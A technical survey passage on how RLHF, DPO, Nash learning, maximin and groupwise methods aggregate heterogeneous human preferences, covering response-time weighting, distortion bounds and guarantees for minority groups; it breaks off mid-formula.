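People tend to decide faster when they care more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this tendency in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, through the drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates in a person's mind as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred answer at a rate equal to the utility gap. The person decides when the walk reaches $b$ or $-b$, so a higher threshold $b$ means more caution. The choices alone, without their timing, follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 2b$.

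Votes for A and votes for B take equally long on average in the uniform population, but in the divided population votes for B take about half as long as votes for A, because most of them come from people with a lot to lose. Echenique and colleagues derived a weight $h_b(t)$ for a vote cast after time $t$. For quick decisions, this weight is roughly $b/t$. If each vote for A counts as $+h_b(t)$ and each vote for B as $-h_b(t)$, the expected value of one person's vote is exactly that person's utility gap. The mean over anonymous votes therefore converges to the average gain from A, even if nobody votes twice.

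The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold and that utility gaps are bounded. The threshold need not be known, since the fastest responses reveal it. The estimate is

$$\hat b = \frac{-\log \hat L(\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}},$$

where $\hat L(\lambda)$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all votes and $\lambda$ grows slowly with the size of the dataset. A refined version converges faster.

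Reading time is a serious obstacle for language models. If every annotator spends a fixed time $t_0$ reading before starting to decide, the estimate rises by $t_0\sqrt{\lambda/2}$, which grows without limit as more data are collected. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for such delays, but real reading times also vary with the text and the reader.

The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the average of the weights fitted to each person separately. Only the direction of the weights was comparable, so they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous choices, it was 0.998 with response times and about 0.994 without. Response times reduced an error that was already small, in a task with two features and almost nothing to read. They are very easy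 to record, but standard preference datasets for language models do not include them.

### Why consistent direct training discards disagreement

Suppose a developer can identify the groups in a population and collects one vote from each group on every pair of answers. Shirali and colleagues asked whether direct training, as in DPO, can then find the policy that is best for average welfare. One way is to train only on pairs where all groups agree. If $k$ groups of equal size choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, then

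$$P(\text{all pick A} \mid \text{all agree}) = \frac{\prod_g \sigma(\beta\Delta_g)}{\prod_g \sigma(\beta\Delta_g) + \prod_g \sigma(-\beta\Delta_g)} = \sigma\big(k\,\beta\,\bar\Delta\big),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. Unanimous votes thus follow a Bradley–Terry formula for the average itself, and a DPO loss adjusted by the factor $k$ is consistent, meaning that it converges to the best policy as data accumulate.

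The divided population can be treated as five equal groups, four of which gain 0.195 from A while one loses 1.0. When one voter from each group compares the answers and all five agree, they pick B, which is better on average, 90% of the time. But they agree only about once in 3,700 comparisons, so each usable label requires about 18,500 votes.

Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, this waste is unavoidable for any consistent loss that depends on the prompt and the answers only through the probabilities the policy and the reference policy give them. Every such loss ignores the pairs on which groups disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data must therefore give up either consistency, as the first-order correction does, or direct training. In their experiment with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues redrew the simulated votes of three groups until all three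 agreed, so the better ranking accuracy they achieved does not reflect the effect of discarding votes.

The indirect method trains a reward model for each group, averages the scores and uses them to relabel the data for DPO. It is consistent and uses every vote, but it needs more training and storage, and strong preferences remain hard to measure. In the divided population, B is better on average only if the minority loses more than 0.78 from A. A developer would need about 7,200 minority votes, none of them for A, to establish that with 95% confidence. If people hit the wrong button once in a thousand votes, the estimated loss will settle near 0.69, below that threshold, and the method will wrongly rank A above B.

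All the methods that infer strength of preference from choices also assume that everyone chooses with the same sharpness, because choices reveal only the product of sharpness and utility gap. If the minority in the divided population chose with sharpness 50 instead of 10, the same votes would mean that it loses only 0.2 from A, and A would be better on average by 0.12. Response times could in principle reveal differences in sharpness, since more cautious people take longer, but the proof by Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone is equally cautious.

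## How much average benefit can still be guaranteed

Votes may not identify the answer with the highest average welfare, but they can still rule out the worst mistakes. In the divided population, A wins 70% of the votes although B is better on average. If everyone's less preferred answer has utility 0, always giving A produces an average welfare of 0.156, and always giving B produces 0.2. A developer who follows the votes therefore achieves 78% of the best possible average. The share can be much lower in other populations, and how low depends on the training method.

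### A ratio from voting theory

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare the method achieves:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)}.$$

Here $W$ is average welfare, $\pi$ is the policy the method produces, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that population. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average welfare, while a distortion of 5 means it always achieves at least a fifth of that.

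Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for elections in which every voter ranks the candidates exactly by utility. These rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose 70 voters value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 30 value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins by 70 to 30, although B's average utility is about 43 times as high. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make this ratio as large as you like. Researchers usually avoid this by fixing, for example, the sum of each voter's utilities. But even then, distortion grows with the number of candidates $m$, at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ for randomized rules and $m^2$ for deterministic ones, and it is infinite for Borda.

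Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang adapted the measure to preference training in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer to a prompt, and chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to those utilities. Everyone has the same choice sharpness $\beta$. The learner gets unlimited comparisons but does not see the utilities. If the learner's policy has to stay within some distance of the reference policy, it is compared with the best policy within that same distance.

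Random choices make the problem easier. With $\beta = 10$, the 70 voters who value A at 0.01 would pick it only 52.5% of the time, while the other 30 would almost never pick it. A would get 37% of the votes and lose. The votes of people with weak preferences partly cancel out, so the result depends partly on how strong people's preferences are.

### The limit for every method

That information is incomplete, and Gölz and colleagues calculated how much welfare its gaps can cost. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

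$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers.

| β | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The proof constructs a population in which every vote is a coin toss. One answer is special. A share $q$ of people value it at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and all other answers at a small number $h$. Votes between two ordinary answers split evenly, because nobody prefers either. Votes between the special answer and an ordinary one split evenly if

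$$q\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big) = (1-q)\,\big(\sigma(\beta h)-\tfrac12\big).$$

For $\beta = 10$ and $h = 0.01$, this gives $q = 4.8\%$. The special answer then has an average welfare of 0.048, and every other answer has 0.0095. But the votes would look the same whichever answer was special, so no method can do better than picking at random. With 100 answers, picking at random gives an average welfare of 0.0099, and the special answer gives 4.8 times as much.

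In general, the special answer is better than the others by a factor of

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\,h} = \frac{\sigma(\beta h)-\tfrac12}{h\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, $(\sigma(\beta h)-\tfrac12)/h$ approaches $\beta/4$, and the factor approaches the bound.

With several comparisons per person, a method might find the special answer, because the same few people would choose it every time it came up. Yet Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for any method that rarely gives an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. In their proof, the special answer narrowly loses to every other answer. Most people would want a voting rule to avoid such an answer, and both standard RLHF and the method that achieves the bound do so.

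### Maximal lotteries

A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the bound. Germain Kreweras proposed it in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. The margin of one answer over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers whose average margin against every other distribution is zero or more. Halpern and colleagues describe it as the solution of a game in which two players each choose a distribution over answers, and the margin is the payoff. Neither player has an advantage, so each can at least break even.

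The earlier cycle among three groups shows how this works. Its margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. Write $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ for the probabilities in the lottery. Against an opponent who always gives A, the lottery loses 0.4 whenever it gives B and gains 0.3 whenever it gives C. Breaking even against each of the three answers requires

$$0.3\,p_C = 0.4\,p_B, \qquad 0.4\,p_A = 0.3\,p_C, \qquad 0.3\,p_B = 0.3\,p_A.$$

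The solution is to give answer A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40%. Every other policy is a mixture of the three answers, so none can beat this one on average.

If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. In the 70 to 30 vote, it gives A every time, so it does not reproduce the split between annotators. It mixes answers only when majorities conflict. Adding exact copies of an answer cannot change the result for other answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

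Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model towards such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. The policy then competes against versions of itself and learns to give answers that the preference model predicts people will prefer to its opponent's. A limit or penalty on drift applies to both the policy and its opponent.

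Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. In their example with five voters, the model trained with standard RLHF named red almost every time, and the one trained with the Nash method named blue, the majority's favourite. When green was left out of the data, both models named blue. When three voters' preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the Nash-trained model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF-trained model settled on green, although green was no better than the other two.

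### Why the lottery achieves the limit

The proof puts two straight lines around the logistic curve. Let $s_0 = \tfrac14$ be the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, where it is steepest, and let $s_\beta = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$ be the slope of the line from the middle of the curve to its value at $\beta$. For a person with utility $u$ for answer $x$ and $v$ for answer $y$,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(s_0\,u - s_\beta\,v).$$

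If $x$ is better for this person, the curve lies below its tangent, so the left-hand side is at most $\beta s_0(u-v)$. Because $s_\beta$ is smaller than $s_0$, replacing $s_0 v$ with $s_\beta v$ can only raise this bound. If $y$ is better, the curve lies below the second line, so the left-hand side is at most $\beta s_\beta(u-v)$, and replacing $s_\beta u$ with $s_0 u$ can only raise this bound.

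The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over the population turns it into a statement about average welfare:

$$P(x \succ y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,\big(s_0\,W(x) - s_\beta\,W(y)\big).$$

Now draw $x$ from the Nash policy $\pi$ and $y$ from the best permitted policy $\pi^*$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including this one, so the left-hand side is zero or more. Therefore

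$$\frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)} \le \frac{s_0}{s_\beta} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is exactly the limit for every method. The developer does not need to know $\beta$. The guarantee holds for any reference policy, any drift limit and any way of choosing the pairs that annotators compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

The same argument shows what happens when the votes also contain errors. If chance reverses each label at the same rate, every margin shrinks by the same factor. The solution of the game stays the same, and so does the guarantee, although the learner needs more comparisons. Errors that favour particular answers can change the solution. But if they move every win rate by at most $b$, the Nash policy still wins at least $\tfrac12 - b$ of the time against the best policy, and the proof gives

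$$W(\pi) \ge \frac{s_\beta}{s_0}\,W(\pi^*) - \frac{4b}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, a bias of five percentage points lowers average welfare by at most another 0.02. Unlike the corrections for mislabelled comparisons, this guarantee does not require anyone to decide which votes are mistakes.

### How standard RLHF compares

Without a limit on drift, standard RLHF moves all its probability to the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the best possible value. The proof has to use the straight lines twice, once to compare the Borda winner with the average opponent and once to compare that opponent with the best answer. They also construct populations in which RLHF does worse than Nash learning ever does. Together, the two results place RLHF's distortion between 3.5 and 6.4 at $\beta = 5$, and between 8 and 25 at $\beta = 10$. For large $\beta$,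 the lower figure is close to $\beta$, which is twice the best possible value.

The same formulas apply to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, for instance, shows users two anonymous models' answers, asks which is better, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. The top model in such a ranking may be several times less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

A drift limit makes RLHF's worst case far worse, because the trained policy may have to choose between two answers whose scores the data barely determine. Take $\beta = 10$ and three answers with these utilities:

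| | X | Y | Z | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Majority | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Everyone else |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 | |

In a direct comparison, 73% of people pick X over Y. Both nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins 0.050% of the time and X only 0.035%. Y wins more often because the minority always picks it over Z, which outweighs the majority being slightly more likely to pick X over Z than Y over Z. If Z appears more than about 3,100 times as often as X or Y in the data, the comparisons with Z determine the scores, and Y scores higher than X.

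This would do no harm if the policy could give Z, which has the highest score and is best for nearly everyone. But suppose the reference policy gives X and Y half the time each and Z almost never. A Kullback–Leibler limit of 1 allows the trained policy to switch completely to X or to Y, since either switch produces a divergence of only 0.69. The limit does not allow Z to be given often, because raising a tiny probability to a noticeable one uses up the whole limit. RLHF therefore switches to Y. As Z's probability under the reference policy approaches zero, the loss approaches a factor of 220, the ratio of X's average to Y's. In this construction the factor is $e^{\beta}/(10\beta)$, or 2.4 million at $\beta = 20$. Nash learning would choose X, since X beats Y in a direct vote.

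Direct preference optimization has the same optimum, so it fails in the same way. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\beta$, if the developer chooses which pairs to compare instead of drawing the two answers independently.

### The 2026 revision

The construction relies on Z dominating the annotators' comparisons while the reference policy hardly ever produces it. At $\beta = 10$, even a 100-fold loss requires the reference policy to produce Z with a probability of roughly $e^{-570}$. In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang left open what happens when the compared answers have the same distribution as the reference policy's answers.

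Haghtalab and three other researchers answered this a year later in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026). They studied RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer truncates the fitted scores before training the policy on them. They measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy by $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the data to its probability under the policy. In what they call a representative range of drift penalties, the distortion is of the order $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$. No method can do better than about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible in that case.

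Both results assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, and that comparisons are unlimited. The assumptions given here for the 2026 result come from the summary in Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. The two results differ in the following ways.

| | Exponential loss (2025) | Loss of order β (2026) |
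|---|---|---|
| Where the compared answers come from | Any distribution, however different from the reference policy | The reference policy, with both answers drawn independently |
| Scores used to train the policy | As fitted | Clipped after fitting |
| Range of β | Large β | β of at least 1 |
| What the proof shows | Some populations lose a factor that grows exponentially with β | No population loses more than a constant times β |

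The example with X, Y and Z shows why matching distributions help. If the compared answers come from the reference policy, annotators mostly compare X with Y, and X gets a score about 1 higher. RLHF then switches to X, as it should. If Z is common in both distributions, the drift limit no longer keeps the policy away from Z.

The revision gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of their own reference policy's answers. Training on a public dataset of answers from other models creates a mismatch, and $B$ can be large even if the models are similar, because it depends on the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose another model wrote an answer of 200 tokens and gave each token a probability 10% higher than the reference policy does. The two probabilities of the whole answer then differ by a factor of about 190 million, which has a natural logarithm of about 19. A bound of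 order $19\beta$ is better than an exponential one, but it guarantees little. The summary for general readers of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, which is true only in comparison with the exponential result.

The constant matters too. At $\beta = 5$, Nash learning guarantees 39% of the best average, but the RLHF bound of "a constant times $\beta$" gives no comparable figure because the constant is unspecified. The 2026 result refutes the argument that disagreement makes RLHF fail exponentially under ordinary conditions, but it does not show that RLHF is as good as Nash learning in the worst case.

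### How often the worst case matters

Distortion describes the worst possible population, which many sets of votes rule out. Halpern and colleagues also define distortion for given votes, as the largest ratio among all populations that could have produced them. Suppose A and B are the only answers, $\beta = 10$, and the policy always gives A. If the vote was 50 to 50, B's average welfare could be up to 5 times A's. The largest possible ratio falls to 2.4 if A won 60 to 40, and to 1.3 if A won 70 to 30. If A won at least about 74% of the votes, it is better on average in every possible population. The full loss requires both a nearly tied vote and many answers. Picking one of $m$ answers at random achieves at least $1/m$ of the best average, so with fewer than five answers a random choice has a better guarantee than the table gives for $\beta = 10$.

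Agreement between people also helps. Let $D$ be the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, and let $R$ be the average amount by which the best policy falls short of giving each person their own favourite answer. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy that no permitted policy beats has an average welfare of at least

$$W(\pi^*) - (D-1)\,R.$$

If everyone has the same favourite and the drift limit allows it, $R$ is zero and the policy is as good as the best one, even if people disagree about all other answers. If $\beta = 10$ and $R = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.2.

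Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on real ratings, from a public tasting in which thousands of people rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, trained on most of the people and tested on the rest. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population. At $\beta = 4$, where the bound for the whole population is 2.07, Nash learning's highest distortion in any group was 1.27. With perfectly reliable choices, where the theory gives no guarantee, it was 1.28. When a language model with various personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.32 and 1.36.

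However, the coffee test could hardly have produced a bad result. Serving the coffees at random, ignoring the votes, gave a worst-group distortion of only 1.12, so the ratings cannot have differed much on average. The researchers also required every policy, including the best one, to stay fairly close to a random choice. For the answers about the sky, random choice gave a distortion of 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were false.

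### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which cannot be determined from comparisons. In the divided population, always giving A yields 0.044 less average utility than always giving B. If everyone values their less preferred answer at 0, the ratio is 1.28. If the 80% who prefer A instead value it at 1 and B at 0.805, the votes and the loss stay the same, but the ratio is 1.06.

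A high ratio can therefore accompany a small loss. In the population with one special answer and $h = 0.01$, picking the wrong answer lowers average welfare by only 0.038, because nearly everyone cares very little. The loss can be much larger when the ratio is lower. If 46% of people value the special answer at 1 and the other 54% value every other answer at 0.25, then with $\beta = 10$ all votes are again coin tosses. The special answer has an average welfare of 0.46 and the others 0.14, so picking the wrong one lowers average welfare by 0.32, although the ratio is only 3.4.

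More reliable choices help when annotators share one utility function, because fewer votes are enough to find the better answer. But when annotators disagree, more reliable choices weaken the guarantee, because the learner must also infer how strongly each side feels, and it can do so only from how often people choose against their own preference. For a 70 to 30 vote, the largest possible ratio doubles from 1.3 to 2.6 when $\beta$ rises from 10 to 20, and it has no limit if people never choose against their preference. Asking annotators to be careless would not help, because mistakes unrelated to utility contain no information about it.

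The relevant $\beta$ also depends on the prompt. If utilities for the answers to a prompt range only from 0 to 0.5, a population with $\beta = 10$ has the guarantee for $\beta = 5$, because votes depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. Distortion is therefore highest on prompts where some people have a lot at stake.

With a drift penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares the Nash policy only with policies that drift no further than it does. A strong enough penalty keeps the Nash policy at the reference policy. The guarantee then holds perfectly because there is no other policy to compare it with, but nobody is better off than before training.

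### One prompt at a time

Gölz and colleagues analyse a single prompt. They assume the policy can assign any probabilities the drift limit allows to its answers, and the data contain enough votes on that prompt. With $m$ equally common answers and one vote per person, the number of votes needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as $m^2$. Real datasets have a handful of votes per prompt, and users' prompts are mostly new.

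The proof can cover many prompts at once because it requires only that the set of permitted policies be closed and contain every mixture of any two of its members. A drift limit defines such a set. The policies that one neural network can represent generally do not form such a set, because averaging the probabilities of two of them may produce a policy that no setting of the network's parameters matches. It is then possible that every policy the network can represent can be beaten by another.

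The preference model has to predict win rates for new prompts from votes on other prompts. Its errors weaken the guarantee as biased votes do, by up to $4b/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, predictions that are off by five percentage points lower the guarantee by at most 0.02. Predictions that are off by 50 points can lower it by up to 0.2, which eliminates the guarantee even where the best policy would give everyone a utility of 1.

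## Guarantees for minorities and groups

An average can be high even when a minority is badly served. Suppose 70 of 100 people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 30 value B at 1 and A at 0. Everyone values a compromise answer, C, at 0.6.

| Policy | Welfare of the 70 | Welfare of the 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
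| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A for the 70, B for the 30 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Among policies that treat everyone alike, always giving A has the highest average. Its distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average to the average achieved, is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though the 30 get nothing. Nash learning and standard training with a weak drift penalty both produce this policy. The other rows show what the 30 could get from methods designed with minorities in mind. These methods differ mainly in how much a developer must know about the annotators.

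### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward function must fit some groups badly. Suppose the 70 pick A 90% of the time and the 30 pick it 10% of the time. The win rate in the pooled data is 66%, which is 24 points from the majority's own rate and 56 points from the minority's. The logistic curve has a limited slope, so a gap between win rates implies a gap between the rewards behind them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then

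$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{g_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\phi^*$ are the weights that fit the pooled data, $\phi_u$ the weights that fit group $u$, $\eta_u$ the group's share of the population and $D$ the largest length of a feature vector. The number $g_u$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups it is the gap between their choice probabilities, 0.8 in this case. With more groups, it is the group's distance from some reference group, minus the largest distance of any other group from that reference group. If three groups all differ equally from one another, $g_u$ is zero and the bound is empty, even though no single reward fits all three.

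A badly fitted reward leads to a policy that is worse for the group than one trained for it alone. But every policy that treats everyone alike has this problem when groups want different answers. Maximin training accepts that and looks for the policy under which the worst-off group does best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

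To find the groups, the algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, during policy training, each step updates the policy to increase the reward of the group whose average reward is currently lowest. The developer needs no demographic labels, but has to know which comparisons came from the same person.

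In one test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences didn't conflict. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equally large, but with 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

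On three datasets, the maximin policies beat the original model between 54.5% and 60% of the time by each group's standards. Standard training on a 10 to 1 mix of the two groups reached 45% to 46% for the minority. However, the maximin reward models learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. Maximin raised the second group's win rate by 8 points on one dataset and by 2 and 3 points on the others when compared with standard training on an equal mix. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

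A more basic objection is that comparisons do not determine which group is worst off, since adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes none of its votes. Suppose the learned rewards match the table, A and B are the only answers, and the drift penalty is negligible. Maximin training then produces a model that gives A half the time. Adding 0.4 to all scores in the minority's reward model raises this to 70%, and adding 1 raises it to 100%. How often the minority gets its preferred answer therefore depends on the developer's arbitrary choice of zero point.

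Measuring each group's loss from its own favourite answer solves this problem, but the result still depends on scale. If the group of 30 chooses twice as sharply as the group of 70, its learned scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the policy gives B two thirds of the time. Maximin also ignores group size. If both groups' scores run from 0 to 1, the policy gives B half of the time, even if the second group has one member instead of 30.

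### Policies that depend on the group

Many chatbots have some information about their users from settings or saved conversations, and could answer different groups differently. If each user belonged to only one group, a developer could train one policy per group. But a user may be a parent, a coffee expert and under 30. Twenty such groups have over a million possible combinations, so training a policy for each one would spread the data too thinly.

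Brodkey and colleagues address this with groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). For each group, the algorithm keeps a weight and a probability distribution over the answers. Each user gets an answer drawn from a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. After a user compares two answers, the algorithm shifts the distributions of that user's groups towards the preferred one, and gives more weight to groups whose distributions would have done better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of all the policies used during training.

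The guarantee covers every group at once. Suppose $T$ people make one comparison each, and group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no single distribution over answers within the drift limit beats the policy among the members of group $k$ by an average margin of more than

$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T\,p_k}} + \frac{8RH}{T\,p_k}.$$

With $m$ answers, $R$ is $m(m-1)/2$ if the algorithm compares random pairs, but falls to $m-1$ if it draws one of the two answers from its current policy. $H$ increases with the drift limit and the logarithm of the number of groups.

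The straight-line argument behind the Nash guarantee turns this margin into welfare. The group's average welfare is at least

$$\frac{s_\beta}{s_0}\,W_k^* - \frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta},$$

where $W_k^*$ is the best average that a single permitted distribution could give this group. With enough data, every group thus gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole, such as 39% of the best average at $\beta = 5$. No method can guarantee more in the worst case, because group membership may be unrelated to what people prefer.

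Guarantees for small groups require a lot of data. With four answers, six groups, no effective drift limit and $\delta = 0.05$, getting $\varepsilon_k$ down to 0.1 takes about 210,000 comparisons from the group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, that means about 4.2 million comparisons overall, all on a single prompt. The number of groups matters much less, since having 600 groups instead of six would not quite double these figures.

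How much a group gains depends on how far its members agree. If the developer can tell the 70 from the 30, each group's members share a favourite, and the policy's results approach those in the last row of the table. But if the developer knows only people's ages, and every age group splits 70 to 30, the policy gives A to everyone. No single distribution could do better for each age group as a whole, but 30% of its members get nothing.

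Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the coffee ratings they had used to test Nash learning. The six overlapping groups were all 3,369 people and subgroups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-served group when people always pick the coffee they rated higher.

| Method | Coffee ratings | AI ratings of answers about the sky |
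|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without the groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The second row shows that the improvement came from using the groups rather than from other features of the algorithm. Both methods that ignored the groups raised average welfare above the level of a random choice but lowered it for several subgroups. In the coffee study, the groupwise policy was only slightly better than serving coffee at random, and the researchers had chosen the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. The policy still did far better than the theory guaranteed. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula for $\varepsilon_k$ gives 0.85 for the whole population, and a margin cannot exceed 1.

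### Reproducing the split

A developer who does not know the groups can still try to represent each view in the answers in proportion to its support. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the 70 to 30 vote, two functions with opposite preferences and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough.

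The developer then trains a separate policy on each function. The system can pick one of these policies at random according to the weights, which produces the second row of the table. It can also show answers from several policies side by side, or let users choose a policy. If users choose well, everyone gets their favourite answer and the developer never has to identify the groups.

A fairly small set of reward functions can be approximately calibrated. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the mean squared difference between the share of these functions that score A higher and the population's share is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 functions keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. But nobody observes annotators' reward functions, and Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with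 exactly known win rates.

Their practical method therefore adds one reward model at a time, training each on the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones fail to explain. It needs several votes per pair. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models were enough for a lower calibration error than any single reward function that just names a winner for each pair. That baseline is easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts 70% for the 70 to 30 vote. The set's advantage is that each function can train a policy with a consistent point of view.

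A theorem also shows that the set can work without extreme reward functions, meaning those that disagree with randomly chosen annotators much more often than the best single function does. Removing them could remove the minority's function. If the same 70 people disagree with the same 30 on every comparison, the majority's function disagrees with 30% of annotators and the minority's with 70%, so the minority's function counts as extreme under the strictest threshold the theorem allows.

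Kim et al. use win rates to put an upper limit on the share of people who have each answer as their favourite. For answer $i$, the limit is $u_i$, its lowest win rate against any other answer, because people whose favourite is $i$ vote for it every time. Their policy gives each answer with probability proportional to $u_i$. If A and B are the only answers and 70% of people prefer A, then $u_A = 0.7$ and $u_B = 0.3$, so the policy reproduces the 70/30 split exactly.

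With three or more answers, win rates no longer determine how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote then splits 50 to 50. The votes would be identical if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Half the people in the first population rank A first, but nobody in the second does. A calibrated set of reward functions could therefore match the wrong population, and nobody could tell from the votes.

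The same construction limits every method that uses only win rates. With $M$ answers, any two could each be the favourite of half the population while all votes are tied. A method must give some answer a probability of at most $1/M$, and that answer may be the favourite of half the population. So no such method can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, which is two thirds with three answers and 2% with 100. The method of Kim et al. guarantees each group at least $1/\sum_i u_i$ of its share, which a developer can calculate from the votes. In the example with three answers, this guarantee is exactly two thirds.

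On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy gave the worst-treated group 49% of its share on average, while standard RLHF and Nash learning gave it none. But the proportional policy beat a random film only 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for the other two methods. The results for language models were mixed. On prompts where simulated users differed in expertise, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B gave the worst-treated group 14% of its share, compared with 13% for DPO. On prompts where users differed in preferred style, the figures were 50% and 38%.

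Both methods treat every vote as a lasting preference, so they preserve mistakes along with values. If 30 of 100 annotators wrongly name Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, a calibrated set must include reward functions with a total weight of 0.3 that score this answer higher. Proportional training would treat such errors as the preferences of a minority. The correction for mislabelled comparisons would also remove the votes of a minority that really holds different values.

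### A reward function for each person

If a developer knows which comparisons came from which person, each person can have their own reward function. One person's comparisons are too few to train a whole reward model, but people's preferences may vary in only a few ways. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that

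$$r_i(y) = \theta_i\cdot\psi(\phi(y)),$$

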